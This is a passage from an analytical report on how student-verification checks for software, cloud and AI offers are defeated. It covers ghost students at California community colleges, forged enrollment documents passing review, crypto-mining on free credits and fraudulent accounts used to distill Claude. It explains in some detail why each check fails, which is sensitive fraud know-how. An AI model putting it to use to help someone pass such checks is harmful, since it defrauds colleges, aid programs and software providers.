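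JetBrains publishes a second list, of domains it no longer approves automatically. The file is called "abused", but JetBrains staff have given several reasons for withdrawing a domain. JetBrains' *학생 라이선스 발급이 안 되는 경우*, a 2024 post for Korean students, said the company blocks a school's domain only after confirmed license violations there reach a certain threshold, which the post didn't disclose. In *Jetbrains student access being blocked*, a staff member said that outsiders might have obtained email addresses at the school, or that someone there might have shared or sold an account.

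In *Request for Review of Educational License Denial*, Fernando asked why JetBrains had rejected his Brazilian university address. Another staff member replied that there was large-scale fraud at some domains, but that the most common reason "by far" was that universities let students keep their addresses after graduation. The staff member was describing the company's own decisions and gave no figures. If this account is accurate, many students at blocked universities are refused because of an alumni policy, and there may have been no fraud at their university.

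Withdrawing a domain makes every student there prove enrollment another way. JetBrains asked Korean students for an enrollment certificate issued within the past 60 days, did not accept student cards, and warned that review would take two to three weeks. On the support forum, people with addresses at universities in Kenya, Hungary and Hong Kong reported being blocked, and staff later approved several of them based on documents. These are individual reports, but the approvals suggest that at least some of the rejections were mistaken. JetBrains conceded that the arrangement was "not ideal" for students or its own staff.

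A list has one entry for a whole domain, and a domain like @pitt.edu covers students, professors, retirees and guests, so leaving it on the list would let all of them in. Adding more domains or reviewing them more carefully wouldn't separate these people. Shah and colleagues also found no clear way to determine which institutions' domains a platform should trust.

When a university changes its policy, whether a check should accept its domain can also change, and the maintainers of a domain list may not hear about it. More than 50,000 alumni accounts at the University at Buffalo were due to close in stages through 2026, according to the university's *Alumni UBmail Retirement*. In the University of Colorado system, Boulder decided to end its alumni accounts, while the Denver and Colorado Springs campuses chose to keep theirs for now. A company relying on addresses from all three campuses would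 have to track each one separately, and even at Boulder it would still accept graduates from the previous year.

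## Enrolling invented students to obtain real accounts

Some colleges give accounts to students whom no employee has met. Unlike the graduates and guests who hold university addresses, some of these students don't exist. These "ghost students" are enrolled under stolen or invented identities by people who don't intend to study. The college keeps records of them as it does for any other student, so an outside company that checks with the college receives the same false information.

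Fraudsters create most ghost students to collect financial aid, and almost all published figures are about aid. Enrollment usually includes an email account, whether or not the fraudster wants one.

### From application form to working account

California's community colleges have had this problem on a large scale since classes moved online during the pandemic. The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges Reserve Funds* (2026) describes a system of 116 colleges and 2.2 million students, open to all Californians with a high school diploma or equivalent. Because these colleges don't choose among applicants, they have less reason than selective colleges to look closely at any of them.

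Nearly every student applies through a state website called CCCApply. The state screens the application, and then the chosen college screens it again and makes the final decision. During admission or enrollment, the college typically gives the student an email account ending in .edu. A student who takes only online classes can get this account without meeting anyone.

The college has the applicant's details but little evidence of who typed them. In CalMatters' May 2026 news report *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*, a deputy chancellor in Los Angeles said many fraudulent applications there carry real names, birth dates and addresses that are probably leaked or stolen. As with an authoritative lookup, a match on such details would not show who had applied. In the Justice Department's *Three Women Indicted for Alleged Scheme that Used Prison Inmates’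 Identities*, prosecutors accuse the women of enrolling California inmates and other victims at a community college in Orange County and drawing nearly $1 million in student loans. The inmates' details would presumably have matched because they were real people.

The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office defines "Email Account Fraud" as fraud that targets the .edu accounts colleges give to new students. The office says that these accounts give access to "free or discounted services", and that fraudsters often use automated scripts to get them and may also use them for spam and phishing. It lists this type of fraud separately from financial-aid fraud, although one can lead to the other.

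### Why every outside check passes

A ghost student can pass all four of the usual affiliation checks. The fraudster controls the student's inbox and can respond to a verification email. The college's login system lists the student as currently enrolled, and the registrar's record matches because the fraudster supplied the details in it. If a company asks for documents, the college may well issue a genuine enrollment letter.

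Checking the registrar's record doesn't catch this fraud because the record itself is wrong. When the identity is invented, a match doesn't even show that someone by that name exists. Adding a second check gains very little, since both checks rely on the same enrollment and will both be wrong.

GitHub demands dated proof where schools issue addresses early. This would stop a fraudster who had only applied, but not one who had enrolled in a class. Repeating the check later works better if the college has discovered the ghost student by then, which can take a while. Burke and Willis (2026), in *Inside California community colleges’ persistent struggle to stamp out financial aid fraud*, report that some fraudsters complete a full semester of courses to appear legitimate and steal aid only in the next one.

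### Suspected fraud in applications

Colleges or their software flag an application when they suspect fraud, so a flagged application is not necessarily fraudulent. The figures below are unaudited official estimates of flagged applications. All come from the CalMatters report except the full-year 2024 figure, which The College Investor, a personal-finance site, reported secondhand. The last column converts each percentage to flagged applications per 100 that passed.

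| Period | Applications covered | Share flagged | Flagged for every 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Statewide | About 20% | 25 |
| January 2024 | Statewide | About 25% | 33 |
| All of 2024 | Statewide | 31.4% | 46 |
| Spring 2025 | Statewide | 34% | 52 |
| January to March 2025 | Los Rios district (Sacramento) | 64% | 178 |
| Spring 2026 | Los Rios district (Sacramento) | About 12% | 14 |

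The statewide percentages rose by 14 points in about four years, so flagged applications roughly doubled relative to the rest. At Los Rios, they then fell to about a thirteenth of their earlier level in one year.

These figures are shares of applications, not of people. One group with the right software can submit thousands of applications, so a few fraudsters could account for most of the 34%. Some flagged applicants are also genuine, and in San Diego, for example, flagged applicants can still get in by proving who they are. A flag therefore doesn't establish that an application was fraudulent or that it was blocked, although RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) said that 31% of applications in 2024 "were fraudulent and were blocked".

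The Los Rios district screens only what the state has already let through, so its figures are not comparable with the statewide ones. Its 64% partly reflects how much the state was missing. The fall to 12% could therefore mean that fraudsters were trying less or that the state was catching more of them first. A district spokesperson credited better filtering on CCCApply, among other things. Fraudsters getting better at hiding would also lower the figure, because undetected fraud is never flagged. But aid losses fell over the same period, so this is less likely to explain most of the drop.

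### How much aid ghost students collect

In the year before April 2025, California's community colleges reported giving more than $10 million in federal aid and $3 million in state aid to fake students, according to CalMatters (2025). That was about 0.6% of the federal aid and 0.2% of the state aid their students had received in the previous year. Chris Ferguson, a finance executive at the chancellor's office, called the fraud "relatively small" and said better detection had probably raised the reported numbers.

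Colleges reported losing nearly $5.6 million in federal aid between January and March 2025 and just under $1.5 million in spring 2026, a drop of about 73%. State aid losses fell from over $900,000 to about $330,000. The 2026 figures may still rise. As of April 2025, colleges had reported only a little over $3 million in federal losses for the first months of that year, so they seem to have found or reported much of the loss later.

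Other published figures are many times larger, usually because they include money that was never paid out. The US Department of Education said in April 2026 that it had prevented more than $171 million of fraud in California. Kiran Kodithala, whose company N2N Services sells fraud-detection software to the colleges, told CalMatters there was no basis for that number. He estimated that his own product had prevented over $34 million since the previous summer, though not every college uses it. Both the department and Kodithala benefit from reporting a large number, and any estimate of prevented fraud depends on a guess about what each fraudster would have received.

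Figures for prevented fraud are easy to confuse with figures for money paid out. The College Investor reports that the department prevented more than $1 billion of attempted aid fraud nationally in 2025. The College Fix's *‘Ghost students’ continue to steal millions in financial aid* attributes a $1 billion figure to the education secretary, but describes it as money paid out to scammers.

The federal government brought its first charges from a nationwide investigation of ghost students on October 29, 2026. According to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026), prosecutors accused five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey of working with foreign nationals to take a combined $2.9 million in federal student aid. The schemes were apparently unrelated, and the investigation covers more than 40 cases. The Nebraska defendant pleaded not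 guilty, and the three in New Jersey had not yet entered pleas. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), authorities also seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency linked to a scheme involving Kenyan nationals. McClallen's *Operation Ghostbusters* (2026) reports that Kenya arrested five people in early December over the alleged theft of $1.8 million in aid.

Officials announcing the charges said they had identified over 830,000 "potentially fraudulent federal student aid accounts". These are accounts with the federal aid system, not with colleges. Officials put the losses at close to $130 million if every account belongs to a ghost student, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of 'Ghost Students' Use AI to Steal Millions In Student Loans* (2026). That is about $157 per account, much less than a normal student grant or loan, so most of these accounts probably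 never received any money.

The charges are theft of government property, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, all in connection with student aid. The evidence that ghost students also claim software comes mainly from the chancellor's office, which describes email account fraud but does not say how many cases there were.

### The missing count of accounts

A software company would want to know how many college-issued accounts belong to ghost students. An application passes through several stages before a college issues an account, and the published figures cover the beginning and end of this process but not the middle.

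| Stage | Best published figure for California | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | About 3.8 million applications in 2024 | Calculated from the row below |
| Flagged | 31.4% of them, or about 1.2 million | Official estimate, reported secondhand by The College Investor |
| Admitted as a ghost student | None | |
| Given a college account as a ghost student | None | |
| Paid aid as a ghost student | No number of people; about $13 million from March 2024 to March 2025 | Official, unaudited, reported by RealClearInvestigations |

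The chancellor's office has claimed that only a tiny fraction of fake students got through, which may be true of financial aid but not of email accounts. According to CalMatters, monthly reports to the office show that colleges removed most of the fraudsters they detected before they could apply for aid. But a college that removes a fake student after enrollment, even before paying any aid, may already have given the fraudster a working email account, and a student offer takes only minutes to claim.

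Some ghost students stay enrolled until a teacher notices them. Ochoa Bogh and Niello, two state senators who requested an audit of the colleges, wrote that faculty have to decide whether to drop students who don't participate or who submit nonsensical work. Meanwhile, real students can't get into the same classes. By the time a teacher reads the coursework, the account has presumably existed for weeks.

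The closest thing to a figure for issued accounts comes from Kim Rich, who teaches criminal justice at Pierce College in Los Angeles. She told The College Fix in 2022 that about 36% of the student IDs her college had newly issued in one week were fake. She has also said that 24 of the 40 students in one of her spring 2025 classes were fake. Rich has spent years looking for ghost students and may be good at finding them, but nobody has published a check of her numbers. One week at one college is also weak evidence about the rest of the state, particularly if fraudsters apply in bursts.

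The percentage of flagged applications can't substitute for the missing figure. Suppose that 34% of applications are fraudulent and that colleges admit every genuine applicant. If colleges stop 95% of the fraudulent applications before issuing accounts, about 2.5% of new accounts will belong to ghost students. If they stop 80%, the share rises to about 9%, and if they stop half, to about 20%. These catch rates are hypothetical, as no college has published a real one. Applying the 34% directly to new accounts, let alone to requests for model weights, would assume that colleges stop no fraudulent applications.

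Even an accurate estimate of ghost students' share of accounts might understate their share of claims on a software company's offers. A genuine student may never hear about a particular offer, whereas someone who enrolled to get the account will probably claim everything it qualifies for.

Official bodies have had little reason to count these accounts. The Education Department Office of Inspector General's *Ghost Students* defines ghost students as aliases or stolen identities that scammers use solely to obtain student aid. That definition excludes anyone who enrolls only for the email account.

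A state audit may fill part of the gap. The California State Auditor plans to count the fictitious students whom colleges enrolled, turned away or later removed in each year since 2020, according to *California Community Colleges*, the scope document for audit 2025-119. The number enrolled would be a reasonable substitute for the number of accounts. The auditor also plans to examine whether the fraud tools could shut out legitimate students, which would be the first official evidence on false rejections. The findings were due in summer 2026. In late June the auditor still listed the report as coming soon, and it does not appear to have been published since.

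### What brought the rates down

California's colleges changed several things between spring 2025 and spring 2026, so it is hard to say which worked. The state improved the filtering on CCCApply and negotiated a discount on N2N's software, which uses AI to look for suspicious applicants. About two-thirds of the colleges had adopted the software by May 2026. The San Diego district began screening applications by hand twice a week. The Los Rios spokesperson said it was hard to identify one thing that had made the difference. Someone could compare the colleges that use N2N's software with those that don't, although some of the latter use a competing product.

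Automated screening should work best against fraudsters who reuse details across applications. At one college, more than 400 aid applications traced to a handful of phone numbers, according to Fortune (2025). A person who submits a single careful application leaves no such pattern. The College Investor describes a one-woman operation in which the coursework was done by hand.

Identity verification addresses the problem more directly, because it checks whether the applicant is the person named. The colleges' governing board voted in 2025 to require it of all students. The chancellor's office had planned to start that October, but by May 2026 only about half of students were going through it, partly because it is difficult to verify people under 18. It was due to become compulsory on July 1, 2026. Flagged applications and stolen aid fell before that date, so voluntary verification can explain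 at most part of the decline, and the decline is not evidence of how well compulsory verification works.

Which students a college verifies matters as much as how it verifies them. In June 2025, the US Department of Education began requiring colleges to validate the identity of first-time applicants for federal aid. This protects the aid but doesn't cover people who enroll without applying for it. The Chancellor's Office describes "fraud scouts", who join a class without requesting aid in order to collect course materials for later frauds. California's rule is more useful to outside companies because it isn't limited to aid applicants, but Burke and Willis report that some fraudsters avoid verification by claiming to belong to exempt groups.

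Identity verification also can't catch people who enroll under their own names without intending to study. The chancellor's office describes "straw students", whom the organizer of a fraud recruits in return for a share of the money. Some use a stolen identity, but others enroll as themselves, so their documents are genuine and their faces match.

The San Diego district asked only flagged applicants to verify their identities. One appeared on a Zoom call with an ID that looked valid and matched the applicant's face, but staff became suspicious because the internet connection seemed to be in Nairobi one minute and in Virginia the next. Victor DeVore, the district's dean of student services, told CalMatters that AI and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, had made fraud harder to detect.

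The call established that the face on the screen resembled the face on the card, but not that the card was genuine or the face was real. In the published account, DeVore doesn't say which of them was false or whether the district ever proved fraud. The connection isn't conclusive either, since honest students also use virtual private networks. But it was the only evidence the applicant hadn't chosen to present, and a software company that later receives only the college's confirmation would never see it.

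The board also considered an application fee of up to $10, which the chancellor's office dropped once fraud rates were falling. A fee makes bulk applications expensive, though it doesn't identify applicants. At $10 each, the 1.2 million flagged applications of 2024 would have cost about $12 million, nearly as much as ghost students reportedly took in aid over a similar period. Genuine applicants would also have had to pay, at colleges meant to be open to everyone.

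The problem persisted in late 2026. Prosecutors say one of the schemes behind the October charges ran from November 2025 to May 2026 (Kagonye, *How Kenyans turned US student aid into a multimillion-dollar fraud racket*). California's losses were falling during the same period. In November, almost five months after verification was due to become compulsory, a college district near San Diego was dealing with a suspected fraud ring. It brought in law enforcement and moved some online classes into classrooms (O'Connor and McWhinney, 2026, *Enrollment 'Fraud Ring' Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction*). A ghost student can't easily attend in person, but if the district issues email accounts at enrollment, the fraudster will have an account before the first class meets.

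## Forged enrollment documents and the limits of document review

A ghost student can send in a genuine enrollment letter, but a person with no enrollment has to forge a letter, timetable, or student card. Document review is supposed to catch these forgeries, but the reviewer usually has nothing from the college to compare them with.

### Google's student offer, from upload to decision

Google offers students a free year of AI Pro, though new sign-ups are now open only in the United States. The student fills in a form, and SheerID looks for a matching enrollment record. If it finds one, the student gets the offer without uploading anything. According to SheerID's *Steps in the verification journey*, most people it checks, including non-students, pass at this stage. If the instant checks fail, the student has to upload proof of enrollment. Google tells students that a manual review follows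 and can take up to 48 hours, but SheerID describes its reviews as a mix of manual and automated work, so it isn't clear how many documents a person looks at.

SheerID normally accepts a class schedule, tuition receipt, transcript, registration receipt or dated ID card. Applicants must show their name, their school and a current date, and can combine several documents if no single one shows all three. The school's name can appear anywhere in the document, as long as it is spelled the same as on the form or very similarly. A student visa or financial aid letter counts only as a supplement.

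Programs differ in which document dates they accept as current. SheerID's general rule allows any date within the current academic year, but on the page it runs for YouTube, it asks for a date within the last three months. A student who drops out in October can use September's timetable until the following summer under the general rule, but only until December under the three-month rule.

The reviewer then compares the document with the form. SheerID advises applicants to type their name exactly as it appears on the document. The applicant supplied both, so a match shows only that the applicant was consistent. By this point SheerID has looked for the college's own record and failed to find it. That could mean the applicant isn't a student, or that the college doesn't share its data.

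SheerID lets applicants try again after a document is rejected, unless it was rejected under the fraud rules, which ends the application. SheerID's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, lists roughly three dozen other reasons for rejection, such as a document being expired or unreadable. For these, SheerID's *Verification Service Definition* (2021) gives the applicant 14 days and two more uploads by default. After the third failure, the applicant has to start again, if the program permits it.

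### GitHub's rules

GitHub treats documents as a basic requirement, not a fallback. It accepts mostly the same documents as SheerID, plus a letter confirming enrollment. It has long refused letters of acceptance, because an admitted student may not enroll. GitHub explained in a 2019 post that it judges everything an applicant has sent across several attempts together.

Some schools issue email addresses before students have paid, so an address from one of these schools shows only that someone applied. GitHub requires dated proof of enrollment from anyone with such an address, but if that document is forged, GitHub has no other evidence that the person is enrolled.

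GitHub also accepts each academic email address for only one account, which limits a forger even when nobody recognizes the forgery. The rule doesn't limit applicants whose schools don't issue email. They can send a school webpage or a letter on school letterhead explaining that policy, and such a letter is no harder to forge than a transcript.

GitHub apparently also compares the application with information outside the document. In nikitos-ctrl's thread *Student application(s) keeps getting rejected within seconds*, another user said that GitHub automatically rejects applicants who are away from campus unless they are distance learners. The name in the account's billing details also has to match the transcript.

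### Why a forgery is hard to recognize

Student documents are harder to check by eye than passports. Each country issues only a few kinds of passport, with many features that are hard to copy, so border officials can learn what a passport should look like. Student documents come from thousands of institutions, each with its own designs, and many are just a page printed from a website. A tuition receipt may contain nothing more distinctive than a logo.

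The reviewer may never have seen a genuine document from the applicant's school. SheerID adds schools to its list as students request them, and it now uses AI to research the requests (SheerID, 2026). Codecademy, which teaches programming online and uses SheerID for its student discount, warns that a request can take at least 30 days. VCFA encourages its students to black out any personal information that SheerID doesn't require. This is sensible, but it can hide signs of forgery, such as a student number that appears twice in a document but was changed in only one place.

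Calling the college would settle most cases, but SheerID's published process doesn't include that step, and adding it would be difficult. SheerID promises results within 20 minutes, 24 hours or 48 hours, depending on the program. A registrar's office might be closed that whole time or refuse to discuss a student with a stranger.

SheerID looks for signs of fraud that it can detect without knowing the school. SheerID (2025) described software that compares uploads to find reused templates and slightly altered copies. By early 2026 the company was identifying reused patterns every hour instead of every 24 hours. Comparing uploads should hinder anyone who submits the same forgery in bulk, but like the screening at California's colleges, it provides much less evidence when someone submits one careful forgery.

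Programs can also act on a suspicious device or location. SheerID's *Protecting your exclusive offer* gives the example of someone who claims to attend Harvard but connects from Russia, and suggests requiring a further step such as document review. Document review is poorly suited to stopping a suspected fraudster, because forged documents are made to pass it. SheerID also offers stronger options, including a government ID and a live check that the applicant's face matches it. These would establish who the applicant is, but not whether they are a student.

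### What image-generating AI has changed

Forging a transcript used to take image-editing software, some skill and a few hours. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* points out that image-generating AI lets anyone do it in seconds, which matters most where checks are cursory. Even if reviewers catch the same proportion of forgeries as before, ten times as many will get through if ten times as many are submitted.

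The most relevant test of human reviewers comes from lending. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms belonging to one of the researchers. AI agents changed the names, addresses and identifying numbers but left the layouts, dates and amounts alone, producing 134 forged files for three fictitious applicants. The researchers hired three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors, and each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing they had been altered.

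The reviewers returned 132 judgments and cleared 115 of the files. They raised a concern related to an actual edit in only 14 cases (10.6%). All 14 involved numbers that didn't agree, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement, and the researchers had knowingly left these mismatches in. On the 31 files without any mismatch, the reviewers found no actual edits. Some thought parts of a savings statement looked edited, but the shading they objected to was in the bank's original.

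This kind of edit is close to what document review has to catch, because the document is genuine except for the identity of its owner. Student documents may well be harder to check, since a timetable has fewer numbers to compare than a bank statement. However, the study had only three reviewers, too few to represent the profession, and they earned a flat $25 or $30, which doesn't encourage long scrutiny. The packages contained no unaltered files, so the study can't show how often the reviewers would have rejected an honest applicant. Ren and colleagues also work for a company that sells forgery detection.

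The ChannelNews article *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a similar result from another experiment. Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to alter details such as totals and dates in more than 3,000 receipts and forms, and people identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time. That is about the rate expected from guessing if they were choosing between a real document and a fake one.

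Software does somewhat better, depending on the document. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 27,000 AI-made document images from 13 generation methods and tested nine existing detectors on them and an equal number of real ones. The best detector averaged 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector the team trained on documents reached 85.3%.

Detectors did worst on edited versions of documents that had never existed on paper. The detector that averaged 70.2% was right only 39.1% and 36.1% of the time on the two sets of these. Even the team's own detector scored only 65.6% and 50.0%. Many class schedules and tuition receipts have never existed on paper either. The test images were mostly receipts, invoices, books and exam papers, so the exact percentages may not apply to student documents.

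Vinogradov (2025), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that freely available image models could imitate the look of official identity documents but consistently failed to reproduce their structural and forensic features. He concluded that people may be overestimating the danger. His findings are less reassuring about enrollment letters than about passports, because the letters have few such features to reproduce.

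Detectors may also improve as researchers give them better training data. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (Qu, 2026) introduces a dataset that includes AI-made fakes of photographed documents, along with a detector trained on it. But a detector's score on a dataset only partly predicts how it will do on real uploads. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) printed invented identity cards and photographed them with three devices to imitate real submissions, and several leading detectors struggled with the images. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on identity documents, calls the difference between test scores and performance in use the "Reality Gap".

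### How much forgery there is

Nobody seems to have published an official or audited count of forged student documents. The available evidence comes from a company that sells verification services and from individual users.

The most dramatic number comes from a user of Google's developer forum who, in *Please stop the free student promos*, described a website that automatically gets people past the student check. The user claimed that the site's live data showed about 200 fake students passing every 10 minutes. At that rate, 28,800 would pass each day, and in 77 days the total would exceed the 2.2 million students in California's community colleges. It's hard to believe that this went on for long. The user may have seen a brief surge, or the site may have inflated the number to advertise itself. Google thanked the user and promised to pass the observations on, but neither confirmed nor denied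 them.

The user described people pasting in a link and receiving approval, which doesn't show which check failed, so even an accurate count wouldn't be a count of forgeries. The post is reasonable evidence that someone was offering a way past the student check, but very weak evidence of how many people used it.

SheerID has better information, but it also has a product to sell. In *SheerID's AI-Powered Shield*, Lassy attributes 42.5% of all fraud attempts to AI and promises that the company's forgery detection is "nearly impossible" to get past. The percentage isn't specific to student documents and doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. The post gives no catch rate to support the promise. SheerID's 2021 service terms call the discovery of significant fraud a "rare case". Fraud may have grown a great deal since then, but service terms and marketing also have different purposes.

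The existence of the hourly search for reused documents is probably more informative than any of these figures. A company would be unlikely to pay analysts to work on it day and night if it seldom received forgeries. People therefore probably submit forged documents in bulk, but the search's existence doesn't show what share of all uploads are forged.

### Real students whom reviewers refuse

Stricter rules catch more forgeries but also exclude more genuine students. GitHub said in 2019 that undated proof and blurry photographs were common problems. A student whose school issues undated cards can be rejected even if the photograph is clear.

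Distance learners have particular trouble. *GitHub Education Application Keeps Getting Rejected* describes the case of WiseCall, who studied remotely at the Open University and had no physical student card. GitHub refused three applications, at least one of them supported by an academic summary from the university, then approved WiseCall based on an ID from UNiDAYS, a commercial student-discount service. In *Unable to verify student status*, an applicant studying remotely at London Metropolitan University from the United Arab Emirates also reported a rejection.

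Name problems also lead to rejections. In *student developer pack application getting rejected because if name issue*, a student reported eight refusals. Commenters pointed out that many students have only one legal name, while forms tend to require two. An applicant in *GitHub Student Developer Pack* corrected a mismatched name and kept getting rejected.

raufzer, in *Solved*, got through after more than nine automatic refusals, having contacted support and fixed several unrelated problems, including a wrongly detected location. A reply to that post described three refusals of high-quality screenshots followed by the immediate approval of a poorer photograph. If that account is right, the software cared more about how the applicant had made the image than about what was in it.

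These are all individual reports, and a help forum attracts people whose applications failed. They show that false rejections happen and what causes some of them, but not how common they are. They probably also leave out many students who gave up after the first attempt.

Asking for more sensitive evidence would drive away some honest applicants. Rijo (2026), in *SheerID*, reported on a survey of 2,001 consumers that SheerID had commissioned. In it, 43% said they would abandon a verification that asked for something like a Social Security or national identification number, while 12% said they would quit because there were too many steps. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but the difference is large enough to suggest that programs lose fewer honest applicants by asking for a second ordinary document than by asking for a national ID number.

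### Catch rate against false rejection

The catch rate of a document review is the share of forgeries it stops, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine students it refuses. A program can nearly always raise its catch rate by accepting a higher false rejection rate, for example by refusing every document that looks slightly unusual.

Suppose a program receives 1,000 uploads, 900 genuine and 100 forged, and can choose between two settings. All the figures in this table are invented.

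| Setting | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Forgeries approved | Real students refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 50 | 18 |
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 |

The strict setting stops 30 more forgeries and refuses 72 more students. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a wrong approval costs.

Real detectors can perform worse. In a smaller test, Fu and colleagues adjusted six detectors so that each wrongly rejected 5% of real documents. The best then caught 59.4% of the fakes and the worst caught 5.3%. With the same 1,000 uploads, both would refuse 45 real students, but the best would stop 59 forgeries and the worst would stop 5.

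The result also depends on how common forgery is, which nobody outside these companies knows. If only 10 of the 1,000 uploads were forgeries, the best detector would stop 6 of them and refuse about 50 genuine students.

If applicants get three independent tries at the strict setting and need to pass only once, a forger has about a 51% chance of failing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and a real student has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three tries at the strict setting would therefore stop about as many forgeries as one try at the lenient setting, while refusing about 1 student instead of 18.

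In practice the attempts aren't independent, as the experiences of students in GitHub's forum show. Someone with an undated card or a single name fails for the same reason every time, so extra attempts mainly help those whose problem was a bad photograph. Forgers also learn from rejections, because an explanation that helps a real student choose a better document also reveals what was wrong with a forged one.

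SheerID can also soften the trade-off by reversing approvals. Its 2021 terms allow this for up to 180 days if later analysis uncovers fraud. SheerID deletes the uploaded documents once a request is complete, so the later analysis presumably relies on other records. Reversing the approval of a year's subscription after three months still saves most of the cost, so a program can be fairly lenient at the start.

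## Cloud credits and AI subscriptions: what the fraud yields and how programs respond

Someone who gets past a student check can use the benefit, sell the upgraded account, or pool it with many other accounts to get more computing power than one account provides. A single account is usually worth little to the fraudster and costs the provider little, so the serious cases mostly involve pooling.

### What one approval is worth

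GitHub's student pack looks like the most valuable target. In a 2019 post, GitHub put its value at over $12,000 per student and called it "an attractive target for bad actors". GitHub (2019) put the figure at over $100,000 by that October, and GitHub (2020) raised it to more than $200,000 in January after adding 22 partner companies. GitHub does not seem to have published a newer total, and the current page, *GitHub Student Developer Pack*, lists the offers without one.

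These totals are apparently sums of list prices, and few people would pay nearly $200,000 for the pack. New Relic, for example, values its free monitoring software at $300 a month, or $3,600 a year, but the software is useless to a fraudster who has no website to monitor, and giving it to them costs New Relic almost nothing. The pack's credits from DigitalOcean, Microsoft, Heroku and MongoDB, which are much closer to cash, come to $662.

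The table shows current terms for two cloud programs and one AI subscription.

| Offer | What an approved student gets | List value | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure for Students | Cloud credit for 12 months | $100 | Microsoft disables the subscription when the credit runs out |
| DigitalOcean, through GitHub's pack | Cloud credit for one year | $200 | The credit is a fixed sum |
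| Google AI Pro, in the United States | A 12-month subscription | About $240 | Google may set different usage limits from those of paying members |

Getting in can cost much less than this. In 2017, sellers were asking $3.50 to $10 for university email addresses with passwords. In the forum thread *Please stop the free student promos*, a user in Morocco reported constantly seeing ads for one-year Google AI accounts at about $5. If this one user's report is accurate, sellers can probably obtain the accounts for less than $5 each, and they expect buyers to pay only about 2% of the list price.

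Buyers have good reasons not to pay more. Google's offer terms (2026) prohibit students from reselling or transferring the subscription and allow Google to terminate it if they do. The seller is also a stranger who may still know the password.

Google loses less than $240 on each false approval as well. It pays for the computing the person uses, and it loses a sale only if that person would otherwise have subscribed. The plan includes higher limits, such as five terabytes of storage, according to MacRumors' *College Students Can Get a Free Year of Google AI Pro* (2026), and unused storage costs Google very little. Google also requires a payment method at sign-up and charges the normal price after 12 months unless the student cancels. If Ruth, the graduate with the old university address, wrongly got a free year, she might well become a paying customer.

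### Mining cryptocurrency on free accounts

Fraudsters can turn cloud credit into money by mining cryptocurrency, or running calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins. Microsoft points out that mining in the cloud loses money for anyone who pays for the computing, so miners abuse free trials or break into other customers' accounts. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* describes gangs that used up the free credit on one account, registered another and started again.

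The security company Sysdig studied one such operation, which it called PURPLEURCHIN. According to TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining*, Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, a service that automates software testing and release. Sysdig estimated that each free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month and that accounts at the other companies cost $7 to $10. If all the accounts were active at once, the providers together were losing roughly $20,000 to $30,000 a month.

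The miners earned very little from this. Sysdig estimated that providers would lose more than $100,000 for each coin mined of Monero, the currency in its example (Cloud Security Alliance's *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions*). It also calculated that the operation would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, as The Stack reported. The two estimates are consistent if one Monero was worth about $137, since $100,000 would cover about 6,700 accounts at $15 each for a month. In that case, the providers lost more than $700 for every dollar the miners made. Because the return was so poor, Sysdig wondered whether the miners were preparing to attack a currency's network, although it thought money was the most likely motive.

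At that rate, mining with $100 of student credit would earn about 14 cents. The comparison is rough, because the credit buys different machines from the ones Sysdig studied, but it suggests that even a weak affiliation check should deter miners if passing it costs them a dollar or two each time. Mining is profitable only when accounts are almost free and software can open them in bulk.

These studies measured free tiers and trials open to the general public, not student programs. They show what people do with free computing, but they can't be used to estimate how often people fool student checks. Microsoft forbids mining in its student terms and can ask students to document how they are using their credit, so it evidently considers the risk real.

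### Pooled accounts at Anthropic

AI companies have a similar problem, but a leading model's answers can be worth far more than the subscription that produced them. Developers can use those answers to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling its model, Claude, without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges.

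| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, but use was probably very uneven. Moonshot had "hundreds" of accounts, so if there were fewer than a thousand, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

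Anthropic addressed affiliation checks in one sentence of its disclosure, saying it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations, which it called the pathways "most commonly exploited" for setting up fraudulent accounts. It did not rank the three pathways or say how many of the 24,000 accounts were educational, and it may have been describing fraudulent accounts in general rather than these campaigns, so any estimate of the educational share would be a guess. The disclosure is still the best evidence that people exploit academic access to a leading AI model on a meaningful scale, because Anthropic runs the checks and can see what the accounts did afterwards.

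The counts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject and used the same post to argue for controls on exports of advanced chips. It said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses and details attached to the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors.

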